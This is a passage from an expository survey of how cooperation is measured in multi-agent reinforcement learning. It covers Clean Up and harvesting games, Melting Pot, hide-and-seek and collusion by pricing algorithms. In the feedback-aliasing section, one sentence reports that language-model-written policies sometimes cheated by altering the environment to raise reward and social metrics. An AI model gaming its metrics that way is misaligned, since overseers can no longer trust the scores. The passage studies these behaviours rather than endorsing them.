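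In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four agents kept the apples growing without reward exchange, but groups of five to seven ate all the apples. For the full group of seven, the average total return was 208 at *s* = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29. The researchers put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, the total was 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25, and they put the level between 0.25 and 0.29. In one recorded Clean Up group, three selfish agents cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared and returned only after growth had stopped. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and got all its reward from its share of the others' apples.

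A level of 0.29 is not directly comparable to the 0.75 of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma because the group sizes differ. An agent that keeps 29% of its own return in a group of seven receives about 12% of each other agent's return, so another agent's apple is worth about 40% as much to it as its own. The corresponding figure is 25/75, or 33%, in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma and 50% in Chicken and the Stag Hunt. By this comparison, the two video games are about as hard to resolve as the matrix games.

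The estimates are less exact than the ranges suggest, partly because they depend on the cut-off for significance. The researchers counted a result as significantly worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and in Clean Up the p-value at *s* = 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would have been the same as for Commons Harvest. The estimates also depend on the agents' starting policies. When the researchers began instead with policies that had only played alone, groups also learned to cooperate at a value of *s* slightly above the estimated range, although more slowly. The self-interest level therefore measures how much sharing agents need to stop behaving selfishly, and they may need less to avoid becoming selfish in the first place.

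The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has some mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that reward the group. In a Schelling diagram of the game, the total return was highest with one defector, and agents were generally better off choosing the cooperative policies even for selfish reasons, which may explain why sharing reward did not raise the total. Eating a shared mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, and the eater benefits later when others eat those. Agents that started learning in a full group missed this delayed benefit and settled on the selfish mushrooms. Their low returns came from this failure to learn, although they looked like the result of a social dilemma.

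### Reward exchange in SocialJax

For *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues tried reward exchange in all their environments. They described the amount of sharing by the value to an agent of another's reward relative to its own, from 0 with individual rewards to 1 with a common reward. In between, they tested 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and they selected the smallest value that achieved at least 95% of the best return. These are some of the results:

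| Environment | Return with individual rewards | Selected value | Return at that value | Return with common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 0.25 | 727 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 0.5 | 162 | 164 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 0.5 | 415 | 398 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0.5 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 0.75 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 1 | 420 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 1 | 505 | 505 |

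In Clean Up, groups that shared all their reward earned little more than half as much as groups that shared part of it. Guo and colleagues attribute this to two known problems with a common reward: agents struggle to tell which of their own actions helped, and some can do nothing while the others work. Although a common reward aligns the agents' interests perfectly, it does not reliably show how well a group could do.

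The value of 0.5 for Clean Up agrees with the earlier experiment, where *s* = 0.25 in a group of seven also makes another agent's apple worth half as much as one's own. The harvesting results differ, with 1 for Harvest: Open and about 0.4 for Commons Harvest. Part of this gap may come from the 95% rule. At 0.75, groups in Harvest: Open earned 393, or 94% of the best return, so they missed the cut-off by much less than the variation between training runs. Guo and colleagues left formal estimates of the self-interest level to future work.

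### What the answer depends on

These methods give precise-looking results, but the results depend on how the researchers obtained their cooperators and defectors. In Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues created free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cooperation. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, the defectors were agents trained on their own rewards, and they usually cleaned too, but waited until the river was dirtier. The first study's diagram therefore compares cleaning with not cleaning, while the second's compares cleaning early with cleaning late.

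Instead of training agents for *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues gave five copies of the language model GPT-6-Luna written instructions to care either about the whole group or only about their own score. They found greed but no fear in their version of Clean Up. There was no fear because a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group where everyone defected, since apples grow only if somebody cleans.

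The results for harvesting games vary more:

| Environment | Source of cooperators and defectors | When defecting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest: Open (*SocialJax*) | Training on common or individual rewards | Only if some others defect |
| Commons Harvest (Melting Pot) | Training with or without reward exchange | Always |
| OpenHarvest (*OpenSocialJax*) | Written instructions to a language model | Always |

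The first row describes a game with fear but no greed, like a Stag Hunt, while the other two describe games with both, like a Prisoner's Dilemma. The maps and rules also differ, so this comparison cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the policies. A direct test would run all three kinds of cooperators and defectors in one environment.

Differences in skill may also affect which game the agents appear to be playing. Guo and colleagues list Coins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which fits its rules, since taking a partner's coin earns a point and only the partner loses any. But in their Schelling diagram, an agent with a cooperative partner does better by cooperating. This may be because the agents trained on a common reward had become better at collecting coins in general. If so, the diagram reflects differences in skill as well as in selfishness. Coop Mining also departs from its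 label. The researchers describe it as a Stag Hunt, in which the motive for defecting is fear, but they measured mainly greed, because cooperators neglect the iron and leave it for defectors.

The choice of training runs also matters. The Melting Pot diagrams took their cooperators from one run and their defectors from another, then averaged 225 episodes for each mix. Averaging more episodes reduces the effect of luck during play, but it cannot show whether policies from a different run would give the same curves. Small errors can also change the label. In the invented Prisoner's Dilemma, fear is only 4, so raising the estimate of S from 8 to 13 would turn the game into Chicken. Leibo and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing new policies from their sets for repeated matches.

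Sorting all behaviour into two kinds can also hide equilibria. Suppose a third policy collects apples peacefully until its partner attacks, then fights back. It earns 30 with a peaceful partner or a copy of itself, and 11 against an aggressive agent, which earns 14. Two agents using this policy are in equilibrium, because switching to aggression would reduce an agent's return from 30 to 14. The original table leaves out this policy, so its only equilibrium is mutual defection. At an equilibrium in such a table, no agent gains by switching to the other listed policy, but an unlisted policy might still do better.

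Using a single pair of curves also treats the agents as interchangeable. Demir and colleagues, who study agents with unequal rewards or abilities, draw separate curves for each agent and require the dilemma inequalities to hold for each one. Suppose defecting would gain one agent 4 points and lose another agent 2. The average gain is 1 point, so a diagram that pooled the two would make defecting look worthwhile for both, although it benefits only one.

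## How reward can hide a change in social equilibrium

Average reward summarises a group's behaviour in an episode as one number. Many different patterns of behaviour can produce the same number, so a group can move from one stable pattern to another without a lasting change in its average reward. In the Chicken game from the first section, the first player earns 4 and the second earns 1 in one equilibrium, and these payoffs are reversed in the other. The total is 5 in both, so the average stays the same when a pair switches between them, even though the exploited player becomes the exploiter. The average can also change while the pattern stays the same, for example when agents that already share an orchard peacefully find a quicker route through it.

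### Opposite failures with the same total

In a simplified version of Cleanup, ten agents each spend the whole episode either cleaning or harvesting. Cleaners collect nothing, and each harvester collects ten apples for every agent that cleans. With *c* cleaners there are 10 − *c* harvesters, so:

$$\text{total reward} = 10\,c\,(10-c)$$

| Cleaners | Apples per harvester | Total reward | Equality |
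|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 20 | 160 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 80 | 160 | 0.2 |
| 10 | no harvesters | 0 | undefined |

The group earns a total reward of 160, or 16 per agent, with either two cleaners or eight. With two, the river is too dirty for many apples to grow, and with eight, hardly any agents are left to pick them. Adding one cleaner would raise the total to 210 in the first case but cut it to 90 in the second. A designer who sees only the reward can't tell whether to add or remove cleaners, but the equality score distinguishes the two cases.

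Ten agents with two possible roles can be arranged in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, but these produce only six different total rewards: 0, 90, 160, 210, 240 and 250. Ninety arrangements share the total of 160. Only the highest total, 250, is enough to work out the number of cleaners, which is five, but not which agents they are.

If these agents cared only about their own reward, neither two nor eight cleaners would be an equilibrium, because a cleaner earns nothing and could collect some apples instead. The example shows how total reward can hide a pattern of behaviour, but not how learning agents move between patterns.

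### Collapse and recovery on the commons

In their harvesting study, Perolat and colleagues tracked such changes during training. They first trained one agent alone on a small map. Its return rose steadily, and it learned to harvest almost optimally without exhausting the apples. The algorithm could therefore learn restraint when no other agent could take the apples left behind.

With a group of agents on a larger map, returns no longer rose steadily. The researchers divided training into three phases:

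| | Naivety | Tragedy | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training episodes** | 0 to about 900 | About 900 to 1,500 | From about 1,500 |
| **Efficiency** | Close to its highest level | Falls to less than half its starting level | Recovers to slightly above its early level |
| **Sustainability** | Declines steadily | Drops sharply | Recovers to slightly above its early level |
| **Tagging** | Fades | Little | Spreads |

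At first the agents wandered at random and ate whatever apples they found. They got no benefit from the tagging beam and soon stopped using it, so peace rose. Apples remained plentiful throughout each episode. Meanwhile, the agents were learning to head for the densest patches, and sustainability was already declining while efficiency was still high. Tracking both metrics would have provided an early warning that was not visible from efficiency alone.

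In the second phase, the agents had become so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to recover. By about 500 steps into an episode, none were left and no more could grow. At the low point, agents collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

The regrowth rule explains why faster picking could reduce the harvest so much. In this version of the game, an empty apple site has a 10% chance per step of producing an apple if more than four apples are nearby, but only a 1% chance if one or two are. Agents that pick fast enough to keep a patch thin therefore make each empty site regrow apples a tenth as fast as it would in a dense patch.

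Recovery began when agents discovered that tagging a rival where apples were scarce left more for themselves. They then learned to tag each other where apples were less scarce too, and peace fell steadily. Efficiency and sustainability rose at the same time because each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, leaving fewer to harvest at any moment. For example, if each of twelve agents is hit ten times in a 1,000-step episode, each is absent for 250 steps and an average of nine are in play. This required only that each agent gain from removing a competitor, not that it care about the supply of apples.

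The earlier run with the beam disabled shows that tagging mattered, but not that it worked only by reducing the number of harvesters. Agents may also have learned to keep their distance from each other to avoid being hit. To separate these effects, researchers could disable the beam and remove agents at random, as often and for as long as tagging did. If the apples survived just as well, the smaller number of harvesters would be enough to explain their survival.

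The single-tagger run described earlier shows that exclusion can also protect apples locally. Inside its territory, the tagger was in much the same position as the agent that trained alone.

Between the start of training and the low point, the agents got much better at finding and picking apples, yet their returns more than halved. Someone watching only the returns might have suspected a fault in the learning algorithm. By the mature phase, efficiency was again close to its starting level, although the agents had gone from harvesting peacefully to constantly removing each other.

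Later papers interpret the recovery differently, which shows how easily it can be misread. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* describes the mature phase as one in which agents balance immediate reward against preserving the commons. *Gossip Agents* (2026) instead attributes sustainability to the exclusion of competitors and rejects voluntary restraint as the cause. The rise in efficiency fits both interpretations. The fall in peace and the run without tagging favour exclusion, at least for the group as a whole, although the single tagger did harvest its own territory with restraint.

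The recovery also depends on how the agents learn. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* reproduced the collapse and recovery in a single run with deep Q-networks, the method Perolat and colleagues had used. Agents trained with PPO never recovered, even with prolonged training and different settings, possibly because PPO learns only from recent play, which is almost all greedy harvesting once every agent has become greedy. A deep Q-network also learns from stored experience, which may include examples from before the collapse.

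The same researchers found a second case in which measuring efficiency alone would have missed a change in equality. They trained a network to predict rewards from comparisons between whole episodes, and the agents then learned from those predicted rewards. When the comparisons favoured episodes with higher efficiency, one version of the method produced efficient groups whose equality steadily declined. When the comparisons favoured a higher product of efficiency and equality, equality ended up high and efficiency was no worse.

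### Feedback aliasing

A language model that tries to improve a policy faces the same ambiguity as the designer in the simplified Cleanup game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego calls the problem feedback aliasing: the reward gives the same value to failures that need different corrections. The experiment worked like this:

1. A language model reads a description of the game and writes a policy as a short computer program.
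2. Ten agents all run that program together, and the results are averaged over five random seeds.
3. The model receives its program and the results, and writes an improved version. It does this three times.

In one condition, the results contained only the average reward per agent. In the other, they also included efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each. The instructions in both conditions asked the model to maximise reward per agent, so the social metrics were extra information and not extra goals. Gallego tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three independent runs in each condition. The average efficiencies were:

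| Game | Model | Reward only | Reward and social metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

In Cleanup, the social metrics raised efficiency by 54% for Gemini and 20% for Claude. Gallego attributes this to the way reward in this game first rises and then falls as more agents clean. If too few clean, apples stop growing and sustainability is low. If too many clean, equality is low, because the cleaners lose a point each time they use the beam while a few harvesters collect the apples. Together, the two metrics indicate to the model whether more or fewer agents should clean.

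The programs offer some support for this. In an example program written with reward alone, only four of the ten agents could ever clean, and each started once waste covered more than a fixed share of the river, from 15% to 45% depending on the agent. In an example written with the social metrics, more agents cleaned as pollution rose. They also moved to wherever one shot would clear the most waste, while the cleaners in the first program fired from where they stood.

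Better positioning makes each cleaner more productive but doesn't determine how many cleaners there should be, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with aliasing. The definitions could also have helped without the scores, since the definition of sustainability hints at how to play by mentioning whether apples remain available later in the episode. Giving a model only the definitions would show how much the scores contributed. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the results varied widely. Gemini's efficiencies in Cleanup ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the metrics.

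Social metrics don't guard against cheating either, since policies that could alter the environment itself sometimes raised the reward and the social metrics together.

### When reward is enough

Showing the social metrics made almost no difference to efficiency in Gathering. Gallego argues that this game has no aliasing because agents mainly lose reward by getting in each other's way. They earn more when their territories overlap less, so the correction for a low reward is always the same.

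Another explanation for Gemini's result is that its policies had almost no room to improve. The map had about 120 apple sites, and an eaten apple took 25 steps to reappear, so the group could collect at most about 120/25 = 4.8 apples per step. With reward alone, Gemini's policies already collected 4.58, or 95% of that. Claude's policies were further from the limit, but their efficiency with the social metrics ranged from 1.60 to 4.58, so an average gain of 0.06 doesn't mean much. The absence of a gain is therefore consistent with Gallego's explanation but not strong evidence for it.

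We can infer a good deal about behaviour from a reward that close to the maximum, because few patterns of behaviour could produce it. At 4.58 apples per step, each of the ten agents collects an apple about every two steps on average, which leaves hardly any time for chasing rivals or sitting out after a hit. Similarly, only one number of cleaners produces the maximum reward in the simplified Cleanup game.

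When reward is further from its maximum, it can be enough to guide improvement but not to describe the group. In Gathering, Claude's efficiency differed by less than 2% between the two conditions, but average equality was 0.72 with reward alone and 0.84 with the social metrics. Gallego's example program from the reward-only condition divided the map into strips but also contained rules for chasing and shooting rivals. The example from the social-metrics condition gave each agent the area it could reach first and never fired the beam. Reward is enough here for a researcher who only wants more apples, but finding out whether the agents fight requires the other metrics.

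### Hide-and-seek

In a purely competitive game, the total reward contains no information about behaviour because one side's gain is always the other's loss. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Touching the objects earned no reward.

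The agents nevertheless went through six strategies and counterstrategies. At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps out of reach, and the seekers eventually learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter. In response, the hiders locked all the boxes before building.

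Each team's own reward is more informative than the total, but it only measures success against the current opponent. Suppose the hiders stay hidden half the time when both teams can only run, and still half the time once the hiders can build shelters and the seekers can climb into them. Their average reward is zero in both cases, even though both teams now play differently. For this reason, *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) rejects the return curve as a way to evaluate training in zero-sum games.

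That paper also shows that the reward curve can help date a change of strategy once somebody has watched the agents and knows what the change is. In its hide-and-seek experiments, the shelter-building phase starts when the hiders' reward begins to rise and ends when it peaks. The curve alone can't show whether the hiders are building shelters or just running faster.

Baker and colleagues identified the strategies partly by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These measures follow the behaviour much more closely than reward does, but the distance an object moves does not show its direction, as OpenAI explained in its own summary of the project. A seeker that drags a ramp towards a shelter and a hider that drags it away can produce the same distance. Ratings such as Elo, which estimate skill from match results, can show that a new policy beats older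 ones, but not whether it has learned a new strategy or got better at an old one.

The researchers therefore also ran transfer tests, in which agents trained on hide-and-seek had to learn separate tasks that required skills such as remembering where objects were or arranging them. They compared these agents with others that started from scratch or had trained by exploring without opponents. The hide-and-seek agents did modestly better on three of the five tests, but they had no advantage at building shelters, which they did routinely in the original game. OpenAI attributes these results to the agents' skills being too closely tied to the game to adapt quickly to a new task. A poor transfer score is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks a skill, although a good score is evidence that it has learned something it can use elsewhere.

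### Would individual returns be enough?

A sceptic could blame averaging rather than reward. If researchers reported every agent's return and when it was earned, much of the hidden behaviour would become visible. In the simplified Cleanup game, a list of ten returns shows whether two agents or eight earned nothing. In the commons study, a plot of rewards within each episode would show that agents stopped eating halfway through. Efficiency, equality and sustainability are calculated entirely from rewards, and only peace requires other data.

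This is a good argument for always publishing individual returns, which take no extra work to collect. But each agent's total still doesn't show the order in which the agents won. If two agents compete for a single prize 1,000 times, they can alternate, or one can win the first 500 times and the other the last 500. Their totals are the same in both cases, but in the second, each agent goes 500 rounds in a row without winning.

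Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, studied this problem in a game where between two and ten agents race to a jar of honey. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several arrive together, but not all, each gets a smaller fixed amount, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The best arrangement that is also fair is to take turns. One of their measures looks at every run of *n* consecutive races, where *n* is the number of agents:

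$$\text{turn-taking score} = \text{average of } \frac{w \times f}{n^2}$$

Here *w* is the number of races with a single winner in the run, and *f* is the number of different agents that reach the jar at least once. Perfect rotation scores 1. If two agents each win 500 races in a row, *w* is 2 and *f* is 1 in almost every run, so the score is about 0.5.

Nearly equal total rewards did not show that five learning agents had learned to share access. The lowest total was 96% of the highest, but the agents' turn-taking score was 0.099, compared with 0.410 for agents that moved at random. Ties can produce this combination because they give every agent that arrives the same reward without anyone taking turns. Random play is harder to beat than it sounds because chance spreads the wins among the agents. The learning agents also used simple algorithms, and better ones might learn to alternate.

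Individual returns work better in some cases than in others. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents settled into a monopoly, which ordinary fairness measures detected. In groups of three or more, rewards looked fair even though turn-taking was worse than chance.

Recording each agent's reward in every race would reveal whether the agents alternate, but recognising that pattern requires a measure of turn-taking, which is itself a measure of behaviour calculated from rewards. Even this complete record misses some differences in behaviour. Each agent gets zero if all five rush to the jar together, and also if none of them reaches it before the time limit. Researchers need a record of the agents' movements to tell whether they were too eager or too hesitant.

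Reward is also ambiguous in the commons game. An agent that earns nothing for 25 steps may have been tagged, be crossing a bare part of the map, or be staying away from apples that another agent guards. The first case can be identified from a log of hits, and a log of positions can help distinguish the other two.

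## Changing partners and forcing deviations to interpret behaviour

Suppose two agents that trained together in Gathering never fire at each other. Each may have learned to fire back when attacked, which makes attacking unprofitable. Or both may have stopped using the beam early in training and never learned to respond to an attack. Their beam-use rate is zero either way. Firing back is a strategy, a rule for responding to others that each agent would still follow with a new partner. If the agents never learned to respond, the peace is specific to this pair and could end as soon as either is paired with a different agent.

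Recording more episodes of the same pair doesn't help, because the events that would distinguish the two cases never happen, so researchers have to cause them. Disabling the tagging beam was one such intervention, which changed the rules of the game. Researchers can also give an agent new partners, force it to take an action it would not choose, or change the messages it receives.

### Unfamiliar partners

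Melting Pot, which supplied several of the games above, tests agents among partners they have never met. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) call the map and its rules the substrate. The agents under test are the focal population, and the background population consists of trained agents whose policies no longer change. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population. Focal agents can train on the substrate without limit, but they meet the background agents only during the test, when they no longer learn. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and Agapiou and colleagues expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

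The designers train background agents to behave in particular ways. In Clean Up, for example, one type cleans only if other players are cleaning. A free-rider could do well among agents that always clean, but it would soon run out of apples among these conditional cleaners.

In some scenarios, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In others, they are visitors who have to fit in with the customs of the background population. A further test fills every place with copies of a single focal policy, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved that way. In each case, the score is the focal agents' per-capita return:

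$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in F} R^i\right]$$

Here *F* is the set of focal agents and *m* is their number. The background agents' returns do not count.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that trained on shared reward. In the suite's Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as a selfish one when they played with their training partners. With strangers, their scores fell closer to those of agents acting at random. These prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so they had never learned to protect themselves against defectors. Counting cooperative acts during training would have made them look better than the selfish agents. Cooperation was still useful in Clean Up, where only prosocial agents did significantly better than random ones.

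Filling every place with copies of one agent exposed a different weakness. In a game about running chemical reactions, one algorithm's agents did well together and in the other scenarios, but copies of a single agent did badly because some agents had learned to do only part of the work and relied on others for the rest.

The focal score is still a return, so it can hide how agents earned it. In Chicken, for example, an agent that exploits cooperators scores higher than one that cooperates with them. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the background population's return and equality. By these measures, prosocial agents were generally better for their partners. In the suite's version of Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the background agents' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because not every background agent found a prosocial partner to exploit.

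### Inferring abilities from contest scores

A contest based on Melting Pot attracted 23 teams, each of which could submit up to three entries to the final round. The organisers tested the entries on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen, mostly for 80 episodes per scenario. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the entries' social abilities from their scores.

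The researchers started from the organisers' list of 16 social demands, such as reciprocity, which marked each demand as present or absent in every scenario. They dropped duplicates, which occurred in exactly the same scenarios. They also dropped any demand that was not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, acting under time pressure, dealing with prosocial newcomers and being a visitor.

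Their model, called a measurement layout, gives each entry an unknown ability $\theta_j$ for each demand *j*, and one base chance $\rho$ for demands that are absent. All of these lie between 0 and 1. The model works in three steps:

1. For each scenario *i* and demand *j*, use the ability if the demand is present ($\delta_{ij} = 1$) and the base chance if it is absent ($\delta_{ij} = 0$):

$$\lambda_{ij} = (1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

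2. Multiply the seven values to get the expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j} \lambda_{ij}$$

3. Compare the expected scores with the observed ones, and use Bayesian inference to find which abilities and base chance would make the observed scores likely.

Because the values are multiplied, a strong ability cannot make up for a weak one. One high-scoring entry from Team 1 had an estimated base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416. Its expected score is 0.837⁷ ≈ 0.29 in a scenario with none of the seven demands, and 0.837⁶ × 0.416 ≈ 0.14 in one that requires only reciprocity. A lower-scoring entry from Team 4 had a base chance of 0.806 and a reciprocity ability of 0.834, which give expected scores of about 0.22 and 0.23 in the same two scenarios. The model therefore predicts that Team 4's entry will do better than Team 1's when a scenario requires only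 reciprocity, although it will do worse when there are no demands.

Tešić and colleagues found this pattern more widely. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions than some of the leaders. The leaders had higher base chances, meaning they did best where the scenario required no social ability. Team 1's entries were exceptions, with estimates above 0.97 for being a visitor, compared with about 0.52 for the Team 4 entry. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used a hand-written policy tuned to particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

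The estimates are less direct than names such as "reciprocity" suggest. The model infers a lack of reciprocity from low scores in scenarios marked as requiring it, rather than from counts of how often an agent returned a favour. Those scenarios may also have harder maps, and the model does not adjust for differences between substrates. Three of the demands, time pressure, ostracism and choice of partner, always occurred together, so the estimate for time pressure could equally reflect either of the other two. Several demands occurred in only a few scenarios, so the estimates of the corresponding abilities are very uncertain.

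Selecting demands by their effect on scores may also have removed real social abilities that happened to occur in easy scenarios. The model predicted some entries' scores poorly, and the researchers compared abilities only for entries where it explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores held back for testing. The results are good evidence that the ranking did not measure cooperation alone, but much weaker evidence about what any particular entry had learned. Researchers could use event logs to test the reciprocity estimates, for example by checking whether an agent cleans more after its partner has cleaned.

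### Forcing a price cut

Changing a single action is a more precise test than introducing new partners, which changes many things at once. Economists have used this test to find out whether pricing algorithms collude, meaning that they keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts them.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of simulated firms to set prices. Each firm chose among 15 prices and could see only the two prices from the previous period. It learned by Q-learning, the method behind deep Q-networks, but with a table of estimates in place of a neural network. The equilibrium price for firms that meet only once is about 1.47, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.92. The researchers measured the result by the profit gain:

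$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after training, $\pi^N$ is the profit in the one-off equilibrium and $\pi^M$ is the profit under full collusion. The average gain across the 1,000 pairs in the main experiment was 85%.

High prices alone do not show collusion, because the algorithms may have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which algorithms with no memory, and so no way to punish undercutting, also kept prices high. In their own experiments, removing the firms' memory left only modest gains. Reducing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, which made future punishment matter much less, cut the gain to 16%. This suggests that the high prices depended on responses to past behaviour, but it does not show what those responses were.

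To find out, they waited until both policies had settled, then forced one firm to undercut for a single period at the price that would earn it the most in that period. Afterwards both firms followed their learned policies again. When the price before the undercut was 1.78, the other firm typically cut its own to about 1.54 in the next period. A random choice among the 15 prices would average 1.70, so the response was not just noise. Prices usually recovered after five to seven periods. The forced undercut lowered the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

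After a small forced price cut, both firms cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argued that this pattern makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were mechanically drifting back to a resting point.

### Punishment or incomplete learning

In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) repeated the test with a price rise instead of a price cut. They found that price wars followed the rise too, although a cartel would have little reason to punish one. Some of their algorithms also settled on outcomes worse than the one-off equilibrium and punished departures from them.

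Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined 1,024 trained pairs with learning switched off. They reproduced the original result, with prices recovering after a forced undercut in 98% of pairs. But when they forced one firm to raise its price to the joint-profit level, the other firm's price also fell in 960 pairs, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51, and then recovered in the same way.

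The recovery itself was weak evidence. The policies respond to the two previous prices, each with 15 possible values, so there are 225 possible situations. Because the policies are fixed, each situation always leads to the same next one, and prices must eventually repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations led to the same cycle, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their pairs, but took this as a sign that the firms could restart cooperation after any deviation. Prices often recovered even without training. Pairs of random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials and took about 14 periods, compared with 99% and five periods for trained pairs.

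A single undercut was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs, but this test assumes that the firm then returns to its learned policy, which may be poor at prices it seldom saw in training. A stronger test is whether any deviation would be profitable. To check this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one firm's policy fixed and calculated the best possible plan for the other, including how to answer each reaction. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both firms were already playing their best response in only one pair.

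The firms could have gained by deviating, but they had almost stopped experimenting by the time prices settled, so they never found the better plan. This fits Abada and Lambin's view, cited in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), that such prices result from imperfect exploration. The paper calls collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious if the algorithms have merely missed a profitable undercut. By this standard, the trained pairs had a real defence against a single undercut but not against a well-planned series of them.

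Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most pairs for a fixed two million steps. When they trained five pairs until their policies stayed unchanged for 100,000 periods, the original stopping rule, the missed gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Longer training therefore seems to reduce the missed gain, although five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

Changing partners supports the same conclusion. When Calvano and colleagues rematched firms from different pairs, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. With learning still on, it recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning off and used an index based on prices, with 0 for the one-off equilibrium and 1 for the joint-profit price. The index fell from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 with a new one. It was about as low (0.138) when both firms came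 from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the drop occurred because the firms had learned how to coordinate with one particular partner, not because they were used to different prices.

Each firm also faced a scripted partner that kept its price high until undercut and then charged the one-off equilibrium price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the firms undercut it and lost its cooperation for good. This shows that these firms had no general rule for keeping a cooperative partner. It is weaker evidence about how they treated their original partners, because the script's prices could lead them into situations they had rarely met in training.

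Other evidence suggests that more collusive policies do have a distinctive structure. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, draw each pair of previous prices as a point, with an arrow to the pair that follows it. They began with a game with three prices, small enough to list all 101 equilibria. In the competitive example they show, all nine points lead straight to the low price. In two collusive examples, every point except the high-price one reaches the high price only through a point where both firms charge the low price, which resembles a punishment.

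In 1,800 pairs trained on the 15-price game, signs of such detours were correlated with higher profits, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. This makes it harder to dismiss the learned responses as meaningless. But a detour through low prices shows only that a deviation is followed by a bad period, not that the period is bad enough to make every deviation unprofitable.

These results also come from simple learners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes more advanced algorithms that, in some runs, learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, with each firm playing a best response to the other. So even if one algorithm fails to learn effective punishment, others may still learn it.

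Researchers could use the same method in a grid world by forcing one of two peaceful agents in Gathering to fire at its partner and then measuring the partner's beam-use rate over the next hundred steps. As a control, they could force an equally unusual but harmless action, such as firing at a wall. If the partner fires only after being attacked, it is responding to the attack. If it fires in both cases, it may be behaving erratically because the situation is unfamiliar.

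### Messages that nobody uses

Agents that exchange messages are especially easy to misread, because a message can look meaningful without affecting any other agent. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it.

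The researchers trained pairs of agents to play matrix games with new random payoffs in every round. Both agents could see all the payoffs, and each sent the other a symbol before they acted. Sending a symbol cost nothing. They measured signalling by speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

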